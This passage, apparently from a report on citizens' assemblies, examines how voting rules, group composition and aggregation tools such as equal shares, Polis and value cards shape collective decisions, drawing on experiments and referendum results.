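- it accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments;
- it gives every member's judgments the same weight;
- it settles each question only by members' answers to that question, and in the same way for all questions.

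A group must therefore either risk contradicting itself or be prepared to overrule the majority on at least one question. An 80 per cent threshold reduces the conflict but does not remove it. If two reasons each win 80 per cent support, at least 60 per cent of members accept both, so the conclusion has a majority but may still miss the threshold.

Political theorists disagree about whether a group should vote on reasons. List describes two extremes in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*. On the "minimal liberal" account, a group should decide only what to do, and its members' reasons should stay private. On the "comprehensive deliberative" account, a group owes people reasons for its decisions and should decide on those reasons collectively too.

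Voting on reasons shows a government why an assembly made its recommendation, but it gives the organisers more power, because they have to list the reasons. The table does not include the view of a member who opposes assisted dying because of what doctors would have to do. Members can also vote tactically. The 30 who accept only the right to choose could vote against that reason, defeating it by 60 to 30 and blocking legalisation. Above all, if members voted sincerely, the assembly would recommend a law that two-thirds of them oppose, which would be very hard to defend in public.

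An advisory assembly would do better to decide by voting on the conclusion, but also publish the votes on each reason and the number of members who accept both reasons. In the example, these figures would show how much support for legalisation depends on whether the safeguards work, which is largely a factual question. Support would double to 60 members if new evidence convinced everyone that they work, and fall to zero if it convinced everyone that they fail.

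List and Pettit point out that a group can also keep its conclusion and give up one of the reasons. A trial vote would reveal the contradiction while members still had time to discuss which reason to reconsider.

### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that majority decisions lose much of their meaning because of cycles and similar paradoxes. One reply is that discussion makes cycles less likely, even if members still disagree. It may be enough for them to place the options along the same line.

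On assisted dying, the options might lie on a line from a ban, through assisted suicide only, to a free choice between assisted suicide and euthanasia. Preferences are single-peaked if each member has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Someone who most favours the ban would rank assisted suicide second and free choice last. With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of members voting, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. The winner is the favourite of the median member, who has as many members on one side as on the other.

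List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved a similar result for connected yes-or-no questions. Majority answers are consistent if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, all those saying yes are at one end and all those saying no are at the other. The 90 members in the example cannot be lined up this way. If the 30 who accept both reasons stand in the middle, they have opponents of legalisation on both sides. If they stand at one end, people who accept one of the reasons will be on both sides of those who reject it.

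*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether discussion brings preferences closer to this pattern. The study used nine deliberative polls of 132 to 343 participants each. Texas electricity companies had commissioned six of the polls, and the other three concerned Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, and local issues around New Haven, Connecticut (an airport and the sharing of tax revenue). Participants ranked three to five options before and after the discussions, on 13 issues in all. For each issue, the researchers found the left-to-right order of the options that fitted the most participants' rankings, and recorded the share it fitted.

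| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (electricity policies, tax sharing) | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate (goals for electricity policy) | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| High (head of state, monarchy, airport) | 3 | 75% | 74% |

Across all 13 issues, the share rose by about 10 percentage points. The largest rise, from 52 to 80 per cent, was on tax sharing, where the options ran naturally from no sharing to compulsory sharing. Agreement on a favourite option increased on only four issues.

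Learning seems to have played a part. On the ten issues with enough questions to measure knowledge, the share rose by 15 points among participants who knew the most at the end and by 5 points among the rest. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the New Haven poll provides better evidence that the discussions themselves mattered. Half of its participants discussed the airport first, and the other half started with tax sharing. On tax sharing, most or all of the rise in each half came around the time it discussed the subject.

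Conformity can also make cycles rarer, but that would be a weaker reason to trust the result. In *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model of preference aggregation*, a 2007 simulation study, simulated voters adjusted their rankings to the majority view among voters with similar rankings. When this influence reached far enough, cycles became less common, but fewer rankings survived. The deliberative polls do not look like simple conformity, because agreement on a favourite fell more often than it rose.

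List and colleagues observed a move towards a pattern that makes cycles less likely. Their study does not show that discussion removes cycles, because on every issue some option beat or tied with each of the others both before and after the discussions. Also, nine of the 13 issues came from the Texas electricity polls, and the researchers describe their margins of error as rough.

The lack of improvement on the three prominent issues matters more for citizens' assemblies, which often deal with long-disputed subjects like abortion and assisted dying. On those three issues, the share rose by 8 points among the better-informed participants but fell by 11 among the others. Riker had predicted that a shared view of the dispute would emerge only on minor issues. List and colleagues reply, fairly, that an issue can be important without being prominent, but this is little help to an assembly considering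 a famous controversy.

A shared line can also leave out some concerns. A disabled member whose main worry is pressure from relatives may not care which method the law allows, and has no obvious place on a line that measures freedom of choice. Whoever defines the line therefore has some influence over whose arguments seem relevant.

Even when members all place the options in the same order on a line, the result can depend on how votes are counted. Suppose 17 of 40 members want to keep the ban on assisted dying, eight want to allow assisted suicide only, and 15 want free choice. Everyone's preferences are single-peaked, so both larger groups rank assisted suicide second. In head-to-head votes, assisted suicide would beat the ban by 23 to 17 and free choice by 25 to 15. Under instant runoff, it drops out first because it has only eight first choices. If its supporters then split evenly, the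 ban wins by 21 to 19.

### Sharing out a package of recommendations

The methods so far choose a single winner, but most assemblies produce a list of recommendations. Suppose an assembly of 100 can choose ten proposals, and 60 members support one set of ten while 40 support another. Choosing the proposals with the most votes would select all ten from the majority's set. A proportional rule would select about six from the majority's set and four from the minority's.

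The Method of Equal Shares, which Dominik Peters, Grzegorz Pierczyński and Piotr Skowron introduced in 2021, is a proportional rule for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. It works as follows:

1. A program divides the budget equally among the voters, as virtual money. Each voter marks the projects they support.
2. For each project, the program divides the cost equally among its supporters. Anyone who cannot afford a full share pays whatever they have left, and the others cover the difference.
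3. The program funds the affordable project with the lowest full share and deducts the payments from its supporters' accounts.
4. It repeats the last two steps until no project's supporters can afford it.

Suppose 100 residents have 100,000 euros to spend, or 1,000 euros each. Sixty live in the north and support three projects costing 30,000 euros each. Forty live in the south and support two projects costing 20,000 euros each. The usual method funds projects in order of votes, so the north gets all three of its projects and the remaining 10,000 euros is too little for either southern one. Under equal shares, every project costs each of its supporters 500 euros, so the north and the south get two projects each, which uses the whole budget.

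The Polish municipality of Wieliczka was the first to use the method, in 2023. Its 6,586 voters had 1 million złoty (about 220,000 euros) to spend on environmental projects, and the method funded 30 of the 64 on the ballot. Flis, Faliszewski, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, recounted the same ballots in the usual way. They found that 18 per cent of voters got none of the projects they had supported under the method, whereas the usual count would have raised that share to 28 per cent and left the south of the municipality without any projects.

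The team included the method's three inventors, and residents might have voted differently if they had expected a different count. But the comparison is simple and the gap is large. Flanigan and Volić report a similar result from Aarau, Switzerland, where equal shares funded at least one project from every district, while the usual count would have funded only city-wide projects and those in the central district.

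The method can give people a reason to hide their support for projects they expect to win anyway. In Wieliczka, an educational path costing 100,000 złoty lost because its supporters had only 93,900 złoty of virtual money left when its turn came. They had already contributed 40,000 to a more popular project that many of them also liked. If they had not voted for that project, and nothing else had changed, they could have afforded the path.

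The Kultur Komitee in Winterthur, Switzerland, used equal shares in a setting closer to a citizens' assembly. Each year its organisers draw residents by lot and invite them to distribute roughly 400,000 francs to cultural projects. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes the 2024 round, in which 37 members took part. Members first voted online. At the final meeting, they could move a slider to see what equal shares would fund with different budgets. They decided to allocate half the money by equal shares, which funded 18 projects, and chose another 17 through discussion.

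Equal shares divided its half of the money slightly more evenly among the voters than the usual count, with a Gini coefficient of 0.14 rather than 0.17. In a survey, 62 per cent of respondents called the method very fair and 23 per cent somewhat fair. Most also liked the even split between voting and discussion, though the organisers had suggested it.

Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, report that splitting the money this way meant members never properly discussed the most popular projects. Some members were also unsure whether to vote for what they liked or for what would be good for the city. In 2025 the organisers therefore assigned virtual money to values as well as to people. The 38 members agreed on eight values and weighted them, giving 19 per cent to curiosity and learning, for example, and 6 per cent to tradition and history. Half the budget went to these values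 and half to individual members. Small groups decided which projects each value's money should support. Afterwards, "voting receipts" showed which members' and values' money had funded each project.

The combined method funded 43 projects. The usual count would have funded 35 based on the individual votes alone, or 33 based on the groups' points alone. This comparison does not isolate the effect of equal shares, because the combined method used both sets of votes and each alternative used only one. Funding more projects also meant smaller grants, which is not always an improvement. Yang and Scheurer acknowledge that people can dispute whether the result was proportional, because the values had unequal budgets.

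Equal shares works best for separate items that compete for limited money or places. Researchers have extended proportional representation to sets of statements written by language models, but an assembly's recommendations are often harder to separate. For example, a proportional rule could select both a plan to close the city centre to cars and a plan to build a car park there.

The usual ballot also records support but not opposition, so a tenth of the members could use their share to pass a proposal that everyone else strongly opposes. That may be acceptable for a small arts festival but would be much harder to accept for a change in the criminal law. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether to legalise assisted dying, there is no package of proposals to divide among the members.

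## What is known about how composition and rules change outcomes

The way votes are counted can change a decision even when no member changes their mind. The mix of members and the decision rule may also affect who speaks and what members come to think before the vote. These effects do not always occur together. A man can speak for half the session without persuading anyone, and a group can reach a decision that few of its members would make alone. Organisers rarely run two versions of the same assembly, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with small groups.

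### Who speaks

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, varied both the number of women in a group and its decision rule. They formed 94 groups of five from 470 students and residents at two sites in the United States. They randomly assigned how many women each group had, from zero to five, and whether it decided by majority or unanimously.

Members knew that they would later earn money by doing a task, but not what the task was. They first had to choose the fairest rule for redistributing their earnings, both for their own group and, hypothetically, for society. The options ranged from letting everyone keep what they earned, through a guaranteed minimum, to equal shares. The groups talked for 25 minutes on average, without a facilitator, and then voted by secret ballot. The researchers recorded each person on a separate track to measure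 speaking time, of which an equal share would have been 20 per cent.

| Women in the group | Average woman, majority rule | Average man, majority rule | Average woman, unanimity | Average man, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

In groups with only one woman, she spoke for 13.0 per cent of the time under majority rule, while the average man spoke for 21.8 per cent. Under unanimity the gap was small. In groups of four women and one man, women and men spoke about equally under majority rule, but under unanimity the man spoke for 28.9 per cent of the time.

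Karpowitz and colleagues had predicted this reversal. They argued that when a group needs every vote, members expect to hear from everyone, which helps whoever is outnumbered. This brings a lone woman close to an equal share of the speaking time, while a lone man, who starts from roughly an equal share, ends up well above it.

The groups with three women and majority rule do not fit the prediction. Women were the majority, so they should have done well, but the average man spoke for 25.5 per cent of the time and the average woman for 16.3 per cent. The researchers suggest that women may need a large majority to overcome their disadvantage, or that the result is noise. There were only seven such groups, so either explanation is possible.

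Quotas for sex usually give discussion tables in citizens' assemblies close to equal numbers of men and women. The nearest cases in the experiment are the groups with two or three women, where women spoke less than men under both rules and the gap was somewhat smaller under unanimity. The reversal comes entirely from the groups with four women, and there were only eight such groups under each rule. An organiser with balanced tables therefore has little reason to choose majority rule to equalise speaking time.

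Members who spoke more also seemed more influential. After the discussion, each person privately named the most influential member of the group.

| Women's position | A woman got the most votes, majority rule | A woman got the most votes, unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Outnumbered (1 or 2 women) | 13% | 25% |
| In the majority (3 or 4 women) | 73% | 53% |

If sex had made no difference, a woman would have come first in the vote in roughly 28 per cent of the groups where women were outnumbered and 70 per cent of the others. Women came first less often than this when they were outnumbered under majority rule, and when they were not outnumbered under unanimity. No lone woman came first under majority rule. The votes measure members' reputations within the group, not whether they changed its decision.

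The recordings also suggest how groups discourage some members from speaking. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant counted an interruption whenever a second person spoke over someone for at least half a second and went on for at least a second. They classed it as positive if it supported the speaker and negative if it objected or abruptly changed the subject. Under majority rule, about 70 per cent of men's interruptions of a lone woman were negative. With four women in the group, the share was below 20 per cent. Under unanimity, the share hardly varied with the number of women. The interruptions men received did not follow the majority-rule pattern under either rule.

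The coding of interruptions as negative was fairly rough. A second coder checked a tenth of them and agreed with the first on whether they were negative 79 per cent of the time, but two coders will often agree by chance. The interruptions come from the same 94 groups as the speaking times, so they help to explain the difference in speaking time but do not confirm it independently.

It is unclear how far these results apply to assemblies. All the participants were white and not Hispanic, because the researchers expected race to have strong effects and would have needed many more groups to study it. Assembly members usually have a facilitator, who can invite quiet people to speak, and they get to know each other over several weekends. The decision rule also usually applies to the whole assembly, so a table of eight may discuss a proposal without deciding anything. A lone woman at that table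 does not gain a veto over her neighbours, even if the assembly requires unanimity.

### What the American groups decided

Speaking time matters more because participants raised different subjects. In *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women’s Distinctive Voice?*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert counted words about children, families, poor people and people in need, subjects that American surveys suggest women give more priority than men do. Under majority rule, women used about 6 such words per thousand when outnumbered and 15 when they were the majority. Under unanimity, they used about 11 in both cases.

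Women who were outnumbered under majority rule also seldom raised these subjects. A woman was the first to mention one in only 6 per cent of those groups, compared with 31 per cent under unanimity.

The groups then set a guaranteed minimum income. Under majority rule, groups with mostly women set it $3,580 higher than groups with mostly men, after adjusting for the site and the number of liberals. Under unanimity, there was no statistically significant difference. All-women groups set an average minimum well above $30,000 under both rules.

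This is the experiment's best evidence that composition can change a decision, but the discussion may not be the cause. If women on average favour more help for the poor, adding women adds votes for a generous minimum even without any discussion. Under unanimity, a few men can block such a majority, so the votes alone could also explain the lack of a difference there. Adjusting for the number of liberals removes only part of this problem.

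Talk does not necessarily bring influence. In groups with few women and majority rule, the more the women emphasised these subjects over taxes and pay, the less generous the group was. However, the researchers did not randomise what was said, so the women may have pressed the point harder in groups that were already against them.

### Ballots and joint statements in Finland

A Finnish experiment in 2006 came closer to a real mini-public. Setälä, Grönlund and Herne (2010), in *Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power*, polled a random sample of 2,500 people and invited them to discuss whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear power plant, and 135 took part.

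*Deliberation and Civic Virtue* (Grönlund, Setälä and Herne, 2008) describes a one-day experiment on nuclear power. Participants took a quiz, read a briefing and spent two hours questioning two supporters and two opponents of nuclear power. They then talked for three hours in 12 randomly composed groups of 10 to 13 people, each with a moderator. Six groups decided by secret ballot, voting yes, no or blank, and the other six wrote a common statement. The researchers set aside an hour and a half for the decision, then repeated the quiz and the opinion survey.

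The method of deciding made no systematic difference to how people's opinions changed, or to the signs of social pressure that the researchers measured. It did seem to affect learning:

| Quiz questions | Gain in correct answers, secret ballot | Gain in correct answers, common statement |
|---|---|---|
| Six energy questions answered in the briefing | +1.11 | +1.38 |
| Four energy questions not answered in the briefing | +0.24 | +0.54 |
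| Five questions on general politics | +0.05 | −0.03 |

Members could not have found the answers to the questions in the second row in the briefing, and both sets of groups had heard the same experts, so the extra learning probably came from the groups' own work. Grönlund and colleagues think that having to write a statement made the discussion more thorough. A simpler explanation is that the statement groups may just have talked about energy for longer, since a ballot takes a few minutes and drafting can take an hour and a half. The advantage was also small, about a third of a question, and with six groups on each side, one or two unusually well-informed groups could have produced much of it.

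Statement groups also ended the day slightly more satisfied with Finnish democracy and more willing to save electricity in a shortage. These differences had disappeared by the time of a follow-up survey three months later.

The Finnish and American results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The American researchers measured who spoke and whom others found influential, while the Finnish researchers measured what people believed and knew. The rules also differed. The Finnish statement groups had to look for viewpoints and facts that everyone accepted, but they did not have to agree on whether to build the plant. The Finnish experiment therefore offers some evidence that writing a joint statement does not push people into changing their opinions. It did not test what happens when an assembly has to reach consensus on a question like assisted dying, where dissenters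 would probably face more pressure.

### Like-minded and mixed groups

Cass Sunstein's warning about group polarisation suggests that composition should matter most when everyone leans the same way. Another Finnish experiment tested this in 2012 by randomly assigning 207 people to discuss immigration either in groups with similar views or in groups split evenly between supporters and opponents. Every group had a moderator, rules of discussion and the same factual briefing. People who initially opposed immigration became more tolerant on average, even when they talked only with other opponents.

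People with the strongest objections to immigration were less likely to turn up, so the opponents' groups were milder than they might have been. Some participants did become more extreme. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, found no difference in social background or in cognitive and emotional profiles between these participants and those who became more moderate. Organisers would therefore find it hard to predict from such features which way a participant will move.

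Deliberative polls provide a much larger set of ordinary, mostly mixed groups. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined 21 polls and counted each group's discussion of each issue separately, which gave 2,601 cases. They looked for three changes:

- a group's opinions become more alike;
- its average opinion moves towards the nearer extreme;
- its average opinion moves towards what its men, or its richer or better-educated members, thought at the start.

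Opinions did not routinely or strongly converge, or move toward the nearer extreme or the initial views of the advantaged members. They became very slightly more alike, and average opinions moved slightly away from both the nearer extreme and the advantaged members' initial views.

The last result complements the American experiment because it concerns persuasion. Men may speak more than women without pulling the group's opinions towards their own. But the researchers, who include James Fishkin, acknowledge that discussion could have different effects when a group has to make a collective decision, which deliberative polls do not require. An average close to zero could also hide some groups in which a few confident people did prevail.

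A German experiment, *Deliberation in Group Decisions* (Jachimowicz and Puppe, 2025), varied both group composition and the decision rule. Each of the 216 participants, mostly students, first split ten points, worth 50 cents each, between themselves and a local refugee organisation. They then joined groups of three, some with similar first choices and some mixed, and discussed the same decision in an anonymous chat for up to 15 minutes. Under one rule, the median vote decided how much each member kept. Under the other, all three had to agree or nobody got anything to allocate. Finally, each person made the choice again alone.

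| Participants | Points kept alone, before | Group vote | Points kept alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, in like-minded groups | 9.0 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Generous, in like-minded groups | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Selfish, in mixed groups | 8.8 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Generous, in mixed groups | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

Groups of selfish people voted to keep about two points fewer than their members had kept when deciding alone, whereas group polarisation would predict that they become more selfish. Generous people became slightly less generous, though the change in like-minded groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

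People chosen for an extreme first answer often give a milder second one regardless of what happens in between. This effect cannot explain much of the change here, because most participants returned almost completely to their first choice once they were alone. The discussion hardly affected what people wanted to do themselves, though it did change what they were prepared to vote for in front of others. An assembly's final vote could also partly reflect this kind of politeness, so surveying members privately some weeks later would be useful.

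The decision rule mattered little overall. Members voted to keep an average of 5.3 points under unanimity and 5.7 under the median rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 37 groups under the median rule, 29 voted unanimously anyway. Groups of selfish people were the exception, voting to keep 6.8 points under unanimity and 7.6 under the median rule. The evidence for this exception is weaker than it appears, because the statistical test treats 48 people as independent although they sat in 16 groups and usually voted together.

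Three people who want to finish a chat about a few euros may agree more easily than 100 people discussing abortion. Still, the result shows that a rule can have little effect if people try to agree regardless. An 80 per cent threshold may likewise change little in an assembly whose members would have broadly agreed anyway, but it may matter a great deal in one that is split.

### Assembly recommendations put to voters

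Experiments can separate the effects of composition and rules, but only on small groups and mostly for small stakes. Referendums involve real assemblies and real laws. In Canada and Ireland, voters have decided on several proposals that came from randomly selected bodies:

| Proposal | Referendum | Voters in favour |
|---|---|---|
| New voting system, British Columbia | 2005 | 57.7% |
| The same voting system, British Columbia | 2009 | 39.1% |
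| New voting system, Ontario | 2007 | 36.9% |
| Same-sex marriage, Ireland | 2015 | 62.1% |
| Lower minimum age for presidents, Ireland | 2015 | 26.9% |
| Letting parliament regulate abortion, Ireland | 2018 | 66.4% |
| Removing the offence of blasphemy, Ireland | 2018 | 64.9% |
| Wider definition of the family, Ireland | 2024 | 32.3% |
| New clause on care, Ireland | 2024 | 26.1% |

Four of the nine votes produced a majority. British Columbia's proposal failed in 2005 only because the government required 60 per cent support in the referendum. Ontario had a similar threshold, but its proposal would have lost even under a simple majority rule.

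Members of the two Canadian assemblies supported their proposals far more strongly than voters did. British Columbia's members backed theirs by 146 to 7, and Ontario's by 94 to 8. Random sampling would explain gaps of 8 or 9 percentage points, but the gaps in the first referendums were about 38 and 55. Members had spent months studying voting systems, which most voters had not, so learning could explain much of the difference. People who volunteer for such work may also be unusually keen to change the voting system, and members may have wanted to unite behind their joint work. The referendum results cannot show how much each of these mattered.

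British Columbia's second vote shows that a single referendum is an unreliable test of whether an assembly is in touch with the public. The assembly's recommendation was the same in 2009 as in 2005, but support fell by almost 19 points. By then voters had seen maps of the proposed electoral districts, and the government had paid for campaigns on both sides. Critics and supporters of the assembly could each cite one of the two results as proof.

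The often-noted close match between Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum and the citizens' assembly is partly luck. In the assembly, 64 per cent had supported abortion without restriction as to reasons, but referendum voters were deciding whether to let parliament make the law. Assembly members had voted on that too, with 57 per cent in favour, and 87 per cent had voted against keeping the constitutional article as it was, so someone looking for a match could choose among three figures. The 64 per cent is still a reasonable choice, because the government had announced before the referendum that it planned to allow abortion on request up to 12 weeks, and voters knew this.

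Ireland's assembly on gender equality recommended replacing the constitution's reference to a woman's "life within the home" with an obligation on the state to take reasonable measures to support care, both at home and in the wider community. The wording the government put to a referendum in 2024 said only that the state would "strive to support" care within families, and some disability campaigners opposed it as too weak. Some people who voted no may therefore have agreed with the assembly, so the defeat doesn't show whether voters would have accepted the assembly's proposal.

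Ireland held two referendums on the same day in 2015, both on proposals from the same convention of citizens and politicians. Voters approved same-sex marriage and overwhelmingly rejected a lower age for presidential candidates, which the convention had backed only narrowly. Because the convention had the same members for both proposals, its composition cannot explain why one passed and the other failed. The subjects, the campaigns and how strongly the convention supported each proposal are more likely reasons.

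Governments also choose which recommendations to put to voters and probably avoid those they expect to lose, so the table is not a fair sample of what assemblies propose. Even a perfect match between recommendations and votes would not establish output representativeness, because some voters may have followed the assembly's advice rather than reached the same view independently.

A referendum cannot show what a different panel or threshold would have produced, since each assembly had one set of members and one set of rules. Organisers could test this by dividing a large random sample into several panels, giving them the same evidence, and assigning some a simple majority and others an 80 per cent threshold. They would need to compare the panels' draft proposals as well as their votes, because members who know they need 80 per cent may not propose ideas they expect to fail.

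## Turning people's values into weights, votes and statements

A decision rule can use only the information that organisers record. A member of an assembly on assisted dying may care about patients' freedom, fear pressure from relatives and distrust hospitals, yet the ballot records only yes or no. Researchers have developed ways to record more, from numerical weights to text written by language models, the programs behind chatbots. Each method requires people to express their values in a particular form and loses some of what does not fit.

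| Method | What people provide | What the procedure stores | How it combines the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted criteria | Scores for each option, and the importance of each criterion | A table of numbers | Adds up the weighted scores |
| Learned models of choices | Choices between pairs of cases | A model that predicts each person's choices | The models vote on new cases |
| Polis | Short statements, and votes on other people's statements | A mostly empty table of votes | Scores each statement by its support across opinion groups |
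| Moral graph | Interviews, and judgments about which values are wiser | Cards describing values, joined by arrows | Looks for the cards that most arrows lead to |
| Text by language models | Written opinions | The opinions, and predicted reactions to new statements | Simulates an election, or picks a proportional set of statements |

### Weighted criteria

In multi-criteria analysis, a group lists what matters, scores every option on each criterion and gives the criteria weights that add up to 1. Suppose an assembly is comparing two laws on assisted dying. Law X has strict checks and scores 9 out of 10 on safety but 3 on autonomy, the patient's freedom to choose. Law Y has lighter checks and scores 4 on safety and 8 on autonomy. If safety has a weight of w, autonomy has a weight of 1 − w, and the totals are:

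X: 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w

Y: 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

Laws X and Y both score 6 when w, the weight on safety, is one half. X wins if w is higher, and Y wins if it is lower. Two members can therefore agree on every score and still choose different laws, and the method shows that they disagree about whether w should be above or below one half.

A weight means little without the scale it applies to. With a weight of 0.6 on safety, X wins by 6.6 to 5.6. If the organisers stretch the autonomy scale so that X, the worse law for autonomy, scores 0 and Y scores 10, but leave the safety scale alone, Y wins by 6.4 to 5.4. The weight is the same, and nobody has changed their mind about either law.

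Averaging the weights can also override the majority's preference. If 60 members give safety a weight of 0.4 and 40 give it 0.9, the average is 0.6 and X wins, even though the 60 members' own weights favor Y. Adding up scores can also rule out compromises. A third law that scored 6 on safety and 5 on autonomy would lose at every weight, even if most members wanted something in between.

Deliberative mapping, which British researchers developed in the early 2000s, preserves more of the disagreement. Citizens and specialists choose their own criteria and weights, and give each option an optimistic and a pessimistic score. The researchers then compare people's rankings instead of merging them into one total. For example, if X's pessimistic score on safety were 7, its lead over Y would disappear for a member who gives safety a weight of 0.6. Better evidence about the checks could settle that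 member's choice, whereas someone with a weight of 0.2 would choose Y with either score.

Public bodies use weighted criteria for serious decisions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old rules considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain, and critics asked whether they were unfair to older people. A 20-year process with repeated public consultation produced a new formula that weighed ten variables, and both doctors and patient groups praised it.

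The final numbers leave out the arguments behind them. A weight of 0.6 on safety shows how much a member cares about it, but not whether they are worried about greedy relatives or careless doctors, and those worries would call for different checks.

### Models that vote for people

Few people could say whether safety deserves a weight of 0.6 or 0.7. Most find it easier to choose between two concrete cases, and a program can work out the weights from their choices. In virtual democracy, a program learns a model of each person's choices and counts the models' predictions as votes on new cases.

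WeBuildAI (Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, 2019) applied this to a food charity in Pittsburgh that had to decide which organisation should get each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance and local poverty. For each new donation, a model of each participant's preferences ranked the recipients, and the program combined the rankings using Borda points. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) cites similar research on self-driving cars and kidney exchange.

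Suppose a volunteer prefers delivering to an area 3 kilometres away with 20 per cent poverty over one 9 kilometres away with 30 per cent, but would choose the farther area if its poverty rate were 50 per cent. The program can infer that, for this person, 6 extra kilometres are worth between 10 and 30 percentage points of poverty. More comparisons narrow the range.

This works only if the person is trading distance against poverty. Someone might instead follow a rule, such as that no organisation should go a month without a delivery. A model that doesn't include the time since the last delivery will turn that rule into a rough weight on something else. The comparisons also record what people chose but not why, so nobody can later use the model to find out whether a new argument would change the vote.

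Language models can also stand in for people in a deliberation. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives do this, because most participants can't spare the time that reading and writing take. But such stand-ins may agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave models the starting beliefs of real participants and had them replay the discussions of 100 groups. Among groups whose members had taken an active part, 52 to 57 per cent of the human groups reached full consensus, and the model groups did so far more often. The task was a reasoning problem, so the bias could be larger or smaller on questions of value. An organiser who relied on these stand-ins could still report an agreement that the people themselves would not have reached.

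### Polis and support across groups

Polis is an online platform that asks for votes on many short statements. It is best known from vTaiwan, a public consultation process that helped to shape Taiwan's rules on ride-hailing services such as Uber. Yang and Bachmann report that vTaiwan has involved more than 200,000 people since 2014 and contributed to 26 pieces of legislation. Polis works as follows:

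1. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements by others.
2. The software puts the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty because nobody votes on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
3. It places people on a two-dimensional map, with those who voted alike close together, and divides them into opinion groups.
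4. It scores each statement by its support across the groups.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the non-profit that runs Polis, gives the formula:

score = the product, over all groups, of (agree votes in the group + 1) / (all votes in the group + 2)

The added 1 and 2 give a statement a neutral value of one half in any group that has not yet voted on it. Suppose there are two groups, and 100 people in each have voted on two statements.

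| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients should choose the method | 95 | 30 | 62.5% | 0.29 |
| Every region needs a palliative care unit | 60 | 60 | 60% | 0.36 |

The first statement has more supporters, but the second ranks higher because both groups like it. The non-profit says the formula is meant to counter the tyranny of the majority, since even a small group can keep a statement's score low if its members are united against it.

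A similar platform, Remesh, scores a statement by its approval in the group that likes it least, which gives scores of 30 and 60 per cent in this example. The organisers usually define the groups in advance. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) used this kind of score and a second method to find statements that both Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders supported.

The two scores can identify different statements as common ground. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of 70 people, a group of 30, and statements that 60 of the 100 approve. Remesh's score is highest when 60 per cent of each group approves. Polis's score is higher when all 30 members of the smaller group approve but only 30 of the 70 in the larger one do, because 3/7 × 1 is about 0.43, while the even split gives 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. A formula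 designed to protect minorities can thus give a higher score to a statement that most of the larger group does not support.

The results also depend on how the software groups participants. Blair and colleagues applied their version of the Polis method to approval votes that nearly 3,000 people cast in an experiment during France's 2007 presidential election. The centrist François Bayrou had the highest approval of the 12 candidates, at 47 per cent, with supporters from across the political spectrum, but the Polis method ranked him 11th.

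Missing votes make this worse. When the researchers hid more than half of the French votes at random, the Polis ranking moved noticeably away from the full ranking, which used all the votes. When they hid votes in the way Polis's own system for choosing statements would, and left only a small share visible, the ranking tended to run in the opposite direction to the full one. In a typical public Polis dataset, participants have cast only 15.5 per cent of the possible votes. Polis itself may be somewhat more stable, because it updates its groups as votes come in, whereas the researchers formed them only once.

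Blair and colleagues propose dividing the participants once for each statement, into those who approve of it and those who don't, and averaging each statement's cross-group support over all these divisions. This was much more stable when votes were missing, but it still leaves a choice of formula. In a Polis conversation about Seattle's 15-dollar minimum wage, the Polis method and two of the new formulas each ranked a different "consensus" statement first, and a city council would draw quite different lessons from the three. The Polis method chose a warning that customers would have to pay more, one new formula chose a statement that no business should pay less than a livable wage, and another chose one calling the policy a good if imperfect start.

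An agree vote also doesn't record the voter's reason. Suppose a statement says that doctors should not administer lethal drugs to patients. People who oppose all assisted dying would agree, and so would people who want patients to take the drug themselves so that they keep control. Polis could rank the statement as common ground, although the two groups want opposite laws.

### Value cards and the moral graph

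Joe Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord, of the Meaning Alignment Institute, think that asking for opinions on policies is the wrong starting point. They want to record the values underneath, which they describe as the things a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. With Ryan Lowe, they published a method for doing this in 2024:

1. A chatbot gives each participant a difficult situation, such as someone asking for advice about an abortion, and asks what would matter in responding well. If the participant answers with a slogan or a rule, it asks what lies behind it.
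2. The chatbot turns the answer into a value card, a short list of things to attend to, which the participant can correct. The system merges cards that describe the same value.
3. Participants see a story about someone who moves from one value to another in that situation, and say whether the person has become wiser.
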